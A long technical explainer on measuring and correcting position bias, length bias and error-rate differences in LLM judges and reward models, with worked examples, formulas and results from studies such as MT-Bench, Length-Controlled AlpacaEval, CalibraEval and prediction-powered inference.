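Suppose a judge compares answers from two chatbots, A and B. The judge would prefer A's answer in 55% of comparisons if order had no effect, but showing a chatbot's answer first raises that chatbot's win rate by 10 percentage points.

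1. **Fixed order.** The overseer always shows A first, and A wins 65% of comparisons. If B is always first, A wins 45%. The order decides which chatbot looks better, and more comparisons don't help.
2. **Random order.** A coin toss decides the order for each pair. A wins 65% of one half and 45% of the other, so its expected win rate is 55%.
3. **Both orders.** The judge compares every pair twice, and the overseer averages the two results: (65 + 45)/2 = 55%.

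Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed the last two methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In the two-order version, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and inconsistent verdicts can count as a tie. If a tie is worth half a win, this gives the same win rate as averaging. For graded scores, the overseer averages the score difference over both orders, as *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does.

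Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise. Suppose the judge picks A's answer in both orders for 45% of pairs, B's answer in both orders for 35%, and whichever answer is first for the other 20%. This produces the win rates above. When the order is random, the coin toss decides every pair in the last group. The table gives the typical error for this judge, measured against the 55%.

| Method | Pairs | Calls | Expected win rate for A | Typical error (points) |
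|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 500 | 500 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Random order | 500 | 500 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Both orders | 500 | 1,000 | 55% | 2.0 |
| Random order | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 1.6 |

As with reruns, an overseer estimating a win rate gains more by using the extra calls on new pairs, if these are easy to get. Judging each pair in both orders is better when the test set is fixed or when each verdict matters, because the overseer can't tell from a single verdict in a random order whether the order decided it.

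Random order also has to be balanced. If A is first in 75% of the pairs, its expected win rate is 60%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (*DIAL*, 2026) tested a more extreme case on three sets of human preferences, with only 5% of the pairs swapped. A model that ignored the order became much worse at predicting people's preferences, while models that estimated each judge's position effect predicted them about as well as before. An overseer who has recorded the order can therefore still correct unbalanced data, as long as the order varies somewhat.

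### Position bias in current judges

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped. The net bias is the difference between the first slot's win rate over both orders and 50%. In the example, the judge flips on 20% of pairs, always in favour of the first slot, so the net bias is 10 points. If the flips had been split evenly between the two slots, the net bias would have been zero and the flips would have been noise.

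In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

Position bias now varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 of them on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. The net bias was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Across the 16 judges with measured flip rates, the median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

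Newer models still change some verdicts when the order of a pair is swapped. In two experiments in *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict on quality in both orders for 54% and 75% of pairs, and a GPT-5.6 model did so for 72% and 75%. The judges could also declare ties, so some changes were between a win and a tie, and the agreement expected by chance is not 50%.

The direction of the bias can depend on the task and the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In both orders, the model picked the second summary shown for 794 of these pairs and the first for one. On MT-Bench, the same model's net bias was just 4 points. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges favoured the first answer on average, and the effect was more than twice as strong in English as in French.

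Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed that moving the source text can reverse the bias. Four judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, all cut to similar lengths. The favoured slot was usually the one next to the article. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article below, the figures were 7% and 26%. A correction measured with one layout would have worsened the bias in the other. Using both orders avoids this problem because the overseer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias.

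The same experiment shows why one number isn't enough to describe position bias. With the article below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120B flipped on 24% of pairs, but its flips favoured each slot about equally, so its net bias was only half a point.

### When averaging leaves an error

Averaging the results from both orders removes position bias completely only if the two orders shift the result by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose A's unbiased win rate is 55%, and the first slot adds 10 points for A but only 4 for B. A then wins 65% of the time when it is first and 51% when it is second. The average is 58%, which is 3 points too high.

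The shifts are also unequal if the position effect is constant in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as Cai and colleagues assume. Their model is

log-odds that the judge prefers A = quality difference ± b,

with plus b when A is first and minus b when it is second. Suppose the judge would prefer A's answer with a probability of 80% without a position effect, and b is 2. The probability is then 97% with A first and 35% with A second, and the average is 66%. Averaging the log-odds instead, then converting back, gives 80%.

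Under this model, averaging the probabilities shrinks A's lead but never reverses it. The error is small when the preference is close to even and b is small. In the 55% example, setting b to 0.41 gives roughly the same 65% and 45%, and their average before rounding is 54.8%. The log-odds correction is also harder to apply, because the overseer needs the judge's probabilities or enough verdicts to estimate them.

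The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position effects are strongest when the answers are close in quality. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar pattern when three judges compared 20,000 pairs of finance questions in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 27% of its lowest-confidence verdicts when the order was swapped, but 2% of its highest-confidence ones. The three judges' consensus flipped on 7% of pairs overall and on 28% at the lowest confidence level.

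An overseer who measures the bias on easy pairs and subtracts it from results on close ones will therefore correct too little. But closeness doesn't always predict which pairs flip. In the *Guardian* experiment, the flipped pairs were barely more similar in wording than the others, perhaps because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases.

### Ties and dropped pairs

If a judge often flips its verdict when the order is swapped, the overseer is left with mostly ties. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of the summary pairs with the article on top, so swapping removed the bias but left a preference on fewer than half of them. In *WARP* (2026), which also converts inconsistent verdicts into ties, Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate was 46%.

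Dropping the inconsistent pairs exaggerates the difference between the systems. In the running example, A wins 45 of every 80 consistent pairs, or 56.25%, so its lead over B grows from 10 points to 12.5. In general, dropping pairs divides the lead by the share of pairs that remain. If the judge flips on 53% of pairs, a 10-point lead becomes about 21 points. The remaining pairs are also the easiest for the judge to separate, so its accuracy on them may overstate its accuracy on the full set. Counting each flip as half a win for each system keeps the original lead, and reporting the flip rate shows what share of the pairs were counted as ties.

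Letting the judge itself declare a tie doesn't reliably help. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, verdicts became less consistent in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. In the layout with the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but its inconsistency still rose from 53% to 70%.

Letting judges call a tie worked better when they assessed the summaries separately on four criteria and wrote an analysis before each verdict. This reduced inconsistency by 44–65% compared with judging by criterion without the tie option or the analysis. But the judges preferred the same summary in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and called the two equal in both orders in 51–67%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the summaries judged equal were equally good.

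### Recalibration without labels

Judging every future pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. An alternative is to estimate the judge's preference for one position from a sample of pairs judged in both orders, then correct verdicts made in only one order. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) does this with the probability that the judge assigns to the label "A". It needs only pairs of answers and these probabilities, with no human labels.

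1. Record the probability of "A" for each sample pair in its original form (s₀).
2. Record it again after swapping the answers' places but leaving their labels attached (s₁), and again after swapping both places and labels (s₂).
3. Fit a curve g that never falls as the raw probability rises. The fit minimises the sum, over all pairs, of [g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².
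4. Apply the curve to the raw probability for each new pair. The output is the corrected preference.

The first two terms penalise inconsistency. The third is needed because a curve that returned 0.5 for every pair would be perfectly consistent but useless. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.70 when one answer is labelled "A" and, after the full swap, a probability of 0.50 when the other answer is labelled "A". These probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.20. A curve that maps 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.40 makes them consistent.

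Li and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o was already consistent. Its average agreement across swaps rose only from 78.1 to 78.5 on a chance-corrected score out of 100. Simply telling the judge to ignore position lowered this score for five of the six models.

The curve can be fitted on a small sample. For GPT-3.5, using 10% of the test pairs achieved over 85% of the improvement from using all of them. But a single curve applies the same correction to every pair with the same raw probability, so it can't account for a bias that varies between such pairs. The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which most of the providers in *Reliability without Validity* don't offer.

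### Longer lists and scoring rubrics

Five answers can appear in 120 orders, but an overseer can balance their positions with five calls by moving the first answer to the end of the list each time, so that each answer occupies each slot once. This doesn't balance which answers are next to each other. Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge directly for a full ranking produced the most position bias of the list methods they compared.

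Some systems still don't vary the order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that shows its judge many candidate solutions in the same order on all three runs, and lists this as a known limitation. Any advantage a candidate gets from its position can then repeat on every run.

Position bias can affect even the score of a single answer, because the judge chooses from a list of score descriptions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on four datasets. They arranged five score descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the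 time and the last 17%.

Averaging over ten orders of the scores, instead of always using the standard order, changed the top-scoring answer for 15–41% of prompts. This happened even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average bias toward any position.

The orders did not need to be exactly balanced, since ten random orders matched human ratings about as well as the ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people, and five gave 87%. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%. The improvement was clearest for strongly biased judges.

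The order of the criteria also affects scores. When judges scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An overseer who shuffles the score descriptions therefore has to shuffle the criteria as well.

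## Removing length bias

Averaging over both orders cancels position bias because swapping two answers changes nothing except their order. An overseer can't isolate length as easily, because longer answers usually have more content. If a judge prefers a 300-word answer about a drug's side effects to a 100-word one, the cause may be the extra words or the two side effects that only the longer answer lists.

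Length bias is the effect of an answer's length on a judge's verdict when the useful content is held fixed. The overseer wants to remove that effect but keep the effect of the useful content that a longer answer may add. The longer answer's win rate combines both effects.

When Zarei and colleagues gave their four judges the first drafts of the *Guardian* summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models redraft each summary until its word count was close to 10% of the article's. The longer summary now won 57% of the time, with an average gap of about one word. Equalising length before judging is the most direct control, but it also removes whatever the extra words contributed. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the longer drafts were better.

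### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects the judge's verdicts instead of the answers. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The correction estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

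1. For each instruction, record the judge's preference and the difference in length, d.
2. Fit the regression: log-odds that the model wins = M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I.
3. Set d to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the predictions. The output is the length-controlled win rate.

M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, φ is the strength of the length effect for that model, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The term I adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Because tanh levels off, the first extra standard deviation of length has a far larger effect than the third.

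Suppose M is −0.4, φ is 1 and I is 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the model has a 59% chance of winning. If the answers are the same length, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

Dubois and colleagues fitted φ separately for each model, so it depends on whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is relatively long. A good model that always writes at length therefore doesn't create a false length effect. But if a model writes more on the instructions it handles best, φ also reflects quality.

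A developer can exploit this weakness. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

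The main test was to ask the same models for concise or detailed answers. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
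| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The length control nearly removed the differences for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by giving detailed answers instead of concise ones. Some of that gain may be deserved, because asking for concise answers can also remove useful content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

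Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena is an imperfect check, because its voters may favour long answers too.

### Style control on arena leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's own leaderboard has a similar correction, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The votes come from people, so this correction removes part of a human preference and not the bias of an AI judge. The leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term is

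γ × (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) then differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length mattered much more than the formatting features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

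The developers of style control warn that their analysis is observational. For example, writing out the reasoning can make an answer to a hard question both longer and more accurate. The regression then attributes some of the effect of that accuracy to length and lowers the scores of models that explain their work.

### Subtracting the trend from reward scores

The same problem affects reward models, which are judges trained on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat this score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. Their method needs no human labels:

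1. Score a large batch of answers and record their lengths.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Subtract that average from each answer's score. The output is the corrected score.

Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 3.0. If a short answer scores 2.5 and a long one scores 3.2, subtracting the average for each length gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.2, so the short answer wins.

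Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. A common alternative, subtracting a fixed 0.001 points per character, lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.21. This fixed penalty had little effect on some models because reward models score on different scales. Using the fitted trend instead lowered the correlation to 0.02, and using both corrections together raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that correction helps than the near-zero correlation, which the fitted trend produces whether or not length and quality are related.

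Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second model to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they alternate between training the two models. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second model's predictions, and the second model updates its estimate of the length effect. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and was much flatter beyond that, so a fixed penalty per token that was right for short answers would overcorrect long ones.

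The researchers compared accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one:

| Reward model | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

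The correction mostly moved errors from one group to the other, so overall accuracy barely changed, but it was still useful for training. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the Qwen reward model's choices, the correction cut the chatbot's average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. The raw win rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the length control.

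### Overcorrection

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If they aren't, subtracting the whole length trend also removes real differences in quality from the scores.

Suppose a judge's scores rise by 1 point for every extra 100 words, but half of that rise reflects better content. A thorough 300-word answer deserves a 7. Two brief 100-word answers deserve 6.5 and 7.5, and the judge scores both correctly. The table shows the effect of removing the trend by subtracting 1 point for every 100 words beyond the first 100.

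| Answer | Deserved | Judge's score | Whole trend subtracted | Half subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, weaker | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Thorough | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Brief, stronger | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Only subtracting half of the length trend ranks all three answers correctly. With no correction, the thorough answer ranks above the stronger brief one, and subtracting the whole trend puts the thorough answer below the weaker one.

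If a share q of the trend is real and the overseer subtracts a share c, the remaining error is the trend multiplied by 1 − q − c. At q = 0.5, subtracting the whole trend leaves an error of the same size in the opposite direction. If more than half of the trend is real, subtracting all of it leaves a larger error than subtracting none. Huang and colleagues' method also allows subtracting only part of the trend, by multiplying it by a constant, but choosing that constant requires an estimate of q.

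Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem too. They note that people often value detail, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. In their own test data, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs.

### Estimating the split

Pairs of answers with nearly the same content but different lengths can isolate the effect of length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. A judge that ignores length should call these ties or slightly prefer the original. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, where the longer answer really was better.

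All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of the second set, but they differed on the padded answers. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

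With 50 pairs and few ties, the 95% margin is about ±0.25 to ±0.28, so Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may have no length preference. Soumik also found that none of the debiasing strategies, which included scoring rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, consistently reduced the preference across judges. One model wrote all the padding, so the results may differ for padding written by people or other models.

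Human labels allow a similar estimate on ordinary answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the 12 judges in 64.9%. Measured from an even split, people's preference for longer answers was about two thirds as large as the judges' (10.2 points against 14.9). If the human choices are correct, subtracting the judges' whole length preference would do more harm than leaving it in. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, found a similar ratio, with a length preference of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges.

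Two problems complicate this estimate. People may also favour longer answers, in which case their labels hide part of the judge's bias. Random mistakes also move a judge's choices towards an even split, as they do with pass rates. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a judge that ignores length but makes random mistakes 30% of the time picks the longer one in only 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). This judge appears to prefer shorter answers, and a noisy judge that does favour longer ones can appear to have no length bias.

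Comparing accuracies avoids the second problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. The judge with random mistakes scores 70% in both groups, so its bias is zero. Zhao and colleagues reduced the Qwen reward model's bias, measured the same way, from 23.8 to 7.9 points.

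An overseer who only needs one system's average doesn't have to separate length from quality, because PPI++ with fresh labels for that system corrects the average whatever the cause of the bias. The separation matters when the overseer doesn't have labels for each system or needs to correct individual verdicts.

### Whether newer judges still favour length

Ten of the 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than people did, including recent models such as GPT-5. The size of the excess varied by judge and language, as these figures in percentage points show:

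| Judge | English | Spanish | Hindi | Average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +14.5 | +16.7 | +7.0 | +11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +9.4 | +11.0 | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | −4.4 | +12.4 | +0.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +8.3 | −2.4 | +2.8 |

For GPT-5, a correction fitted to the Spanish answers would have made its English verdicts worse. The Spanish figures come from only 86 pairs of answers, but the excess preference for longer answers also varied by criterion. Across all judges, it averaged 6.5 points for how natural an answer sounded and 1.4 for relevance. For overall quality, it was close to zero when the answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

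The two kinds of test can rank judges differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's pairs, but had one of the smaller excesses in *PRIMEAPE*. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. A judge's response to pure padding therefore doesn't predict how it treats ordinary long answers, which also differ in content.

On some tasks, judges show little length bias to correct. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and a judge's scores. The sign of the correlation changed with the task and the model that wrote the answers. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but did not score higher as a result.

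Length can also affect how often a judge is wrong, and subtracting a trend doesn't fix that. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of the datasets, but this pattern didn't hold across all six.

An overseer can therefore reuse a published method but not its fitted coefficients. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* and Soumik's study date from 2025 or earlier, so the overseer needs to measure a newer judge's bias on the task and in the language it will be used for. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of pairs, it takes about 460 labelled pairs to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how much more often the judge prefers the longer answer than people do.

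## Comparing systems when the bias differs between them

An overseer choosing between the current model and its proposed replacement only needs the difference between their scores, and a bias that is the same for both models cancels out of that difference. This is the strongest simple argument for a biased but consistent judge, but it depends on the bias being the same for both models.

### When a constant bias cancels

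Suppose the current model's answers deserve 0.60 on average and the replacement's deserve 0.63. Judge A from the earlier example scores everything 0.10 too high, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Judge B has no bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.30. To measure the gap between the two averages with a standard error of 0.01, A has to score 50 answers from each model, and B has to score 1,800 from each.

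Now suppose A overrates the current model by 0.14 and the replacement by 0.10.

| | Current model | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| Judge A, same bias for both | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| Judge A, different biases | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two biases. Here that difference is larger than the true gap, so the worse model scores higher. Marking more answers makes this wrong result look more certain. With 5,000 answers from each model, the standard error is 0.001 and the false lead is ten times as large. Judge B would rank the models correctly with that many answers, if its bias really is zero for both.

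Checking A still takes far fewer labels than checking B. Measuring the difference between A's biases on the two models to within ±0.01 takes about 190 labels per model, compared with about 6,900 for B.

A bias that is similar for every system can still hide the differences between them. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, describes a judge that overrated three versions of a search system by similar amounts, and its raw scores couldn't separate them. A constant shift alone would have left the gaps between versions intact, so the judge probably also shrank them, as a yes-or-no judge does. PPI with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts produced a ranking, which a live test on customers confirmed. The top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%.

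### How noise weakens correlations

Overseers also use judges to study trends, such as whether larger models give safer answers. A noisy judge can bias such a study even if its scores are right on average.

A judge's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the judge's errors have one of 0.15, the reliability is 0.0400/(0.0400 + 0.0225) = 0.64. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by both of their standard deviations. Random errors don't change the covariance between quality and model size, because they are unrelated to size, but they make the scores more spread out. Hence

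observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

A true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the covariance or the spread, so a judge with only a constant bias still gives 0.60. With the same spread in quality, the correlation would be 0.58 with A's scores and 0.33 with B's. Scoring more cases with B narrows the interval around 0.33 but doesn't move it towards 0.60.

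An overseer who knows the judge's reliability can recover the 0.60 by dividing the observed value by the square root of that reliability. But a reliability estimate from rerunning the same judge will be too high, because a misreading that recurs on every run looks like a real difference in quality.

Random error in the judge's scores leaves the slope of a trend correct on average if the score is the outcome, as in the average gain per release. If the score is the predictor, as when an overseer checks whether judged helpfulness predicts that users will return, random error shrinks the slope to 64% of its true value. Errors in pass-or-fail verdicts multiply the slope by J even when the verdict is the outcome.

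Noise can also create a false difference between groups of systems. If a judge has a reliability of 0.64 on one company's models and 0.36 on another's, a true correlation of 0.60 in both groups appears as 0.48 in the first group and 0.36 in the second.

### Sharing one calibration set

If a pass-or-fail judge has the same error rates for two systems, dividing the raw gap by J recovers the true one:

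estimated gap = (pass rate of X − pass rate of Y)/J.

One calibration set can then serve both systems. Fiedler calls this shared calibration and examines what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the systems.

Dividing by J then enlarges the error too. Suppose the judge accepts 5 percentage points fewer of X's outputs than of Y's, among good and bad outputs alike. The raw gap is 5 points too low, and the shared correction makes it 10 points too low if J is 0.5 and 50 points too low if J is 0.1. Switching to another formula doesn't avoid this 1/J amplification. Fiedler proves that PPI++ turns into Rogan–Gladen if it has to stay unbiased while using another system's labels.

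Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and ΔJ, the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If ΔJ is clearly different from zero, the systems can't share a calibration set. Systems with a ΔJ of zero may still need separate sets, because differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out. This happens in the example above, where the judge's sensitivity is 5 points lower for X and its specificity is 5 points higher. An overseer therefore also has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

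Fiedler simulated two systems with a true gap of 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one system and ΔJ grew from zero to 0.3. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. In another set, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while J varied, and the shared intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate values of J. PPI++ with separate labels for each system kept coverage close to 95% as J fell, though the simulated data fitted its assumptions well.

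### Two models on biology and mathematics

The same paper tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key shows whether each answer is correct. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. A third of the questions were used for calibration. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the model in use and Gemma 3 a new challenger. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

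| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 | −0.218 | −0.089 | −0.057 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 | −0.066 | −0.037 | −0.008 |
| PPI++, separate | +0.149 | +0.137 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

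In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges' raw verdicts put Qwen ahead. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −0.127 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gave −0.33. Its 95% intervals for the two judges, −0.493 to −0.194 and −0.341 to −0.117, were entirely below zero, wrongly favoring Qwen. Checking ΔJ would have revealed the problem, because it was −0.29 for one judge and −0.35 for the other, and both intervals were well below zero.

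Separate labels helped Rogan–Gladen little. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, and the interval for the gap ran from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ got the sign right with half as many labels, but its estimates were about three times the true gap. Its interval for Mistral Large, 0.059 to 0.237, excluded the true gap, and its interval for Gemma 4, 0.042 to 0.224, barely contained it. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels. The estimates for both judges used the same labelled questions, so an unlucky split may explain much of the overestimate.

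The mathematics result shows the risk of using a shared correction when two models are close. The models were practically tied, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Qwen significantly ahead both times. With Mistral Large, this happened because the judge's sensitivity differed between the models. It accepted 95% of Qwen's correct answers and 89% of Gemma 3's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The intervals for ΔJ were also far too wide to rule out a mismatch that matters in a near-tie. They extended between 0.11 and 0.17 either way, even with roughly 240 to 430 labelled answers per model. PPI++ estimated a gap close to zero, and its intervals contained the true value.

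Raw verdicts sometimes gave the right gap by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overstated both by about 39 points, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. But J was below 0.2 for both models, and if the judge's error rates had been the same for each, the raw gap would have been only about 0.4 points. Differences between the error rates happened to make up the rest. Gemma 4, which had a higher J on the same answers, put Qwen 4 points ahead.

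Separate corrections also complicate rankings. Dorner and colleagues show that an overseer can estimate the gap between two systems more precisely by choosing the PPI++ weights for that gap instead of for each system's score. A system then has a different score in every comparison, and the results may not fit into one order. For example, X can beat Y and Y can beat Z, but Z can beat X.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

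Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can rank systems in exactly the wrong order. Their proof covers the earlier case of two-option questions where every system correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. System X is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and system Y on the same 80 and 10 more. The judge accepts the 80 shared correct answers and, because it makes the same mistakes, every wrong one. It rejects only the extra correct answers, so X scores 95% and Y scores 90%. In general,

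judged accuracy = 1 + judge's accuracy − true accuracy,

and each further correct answer lowers a system's score. A perfect system would score 80%.

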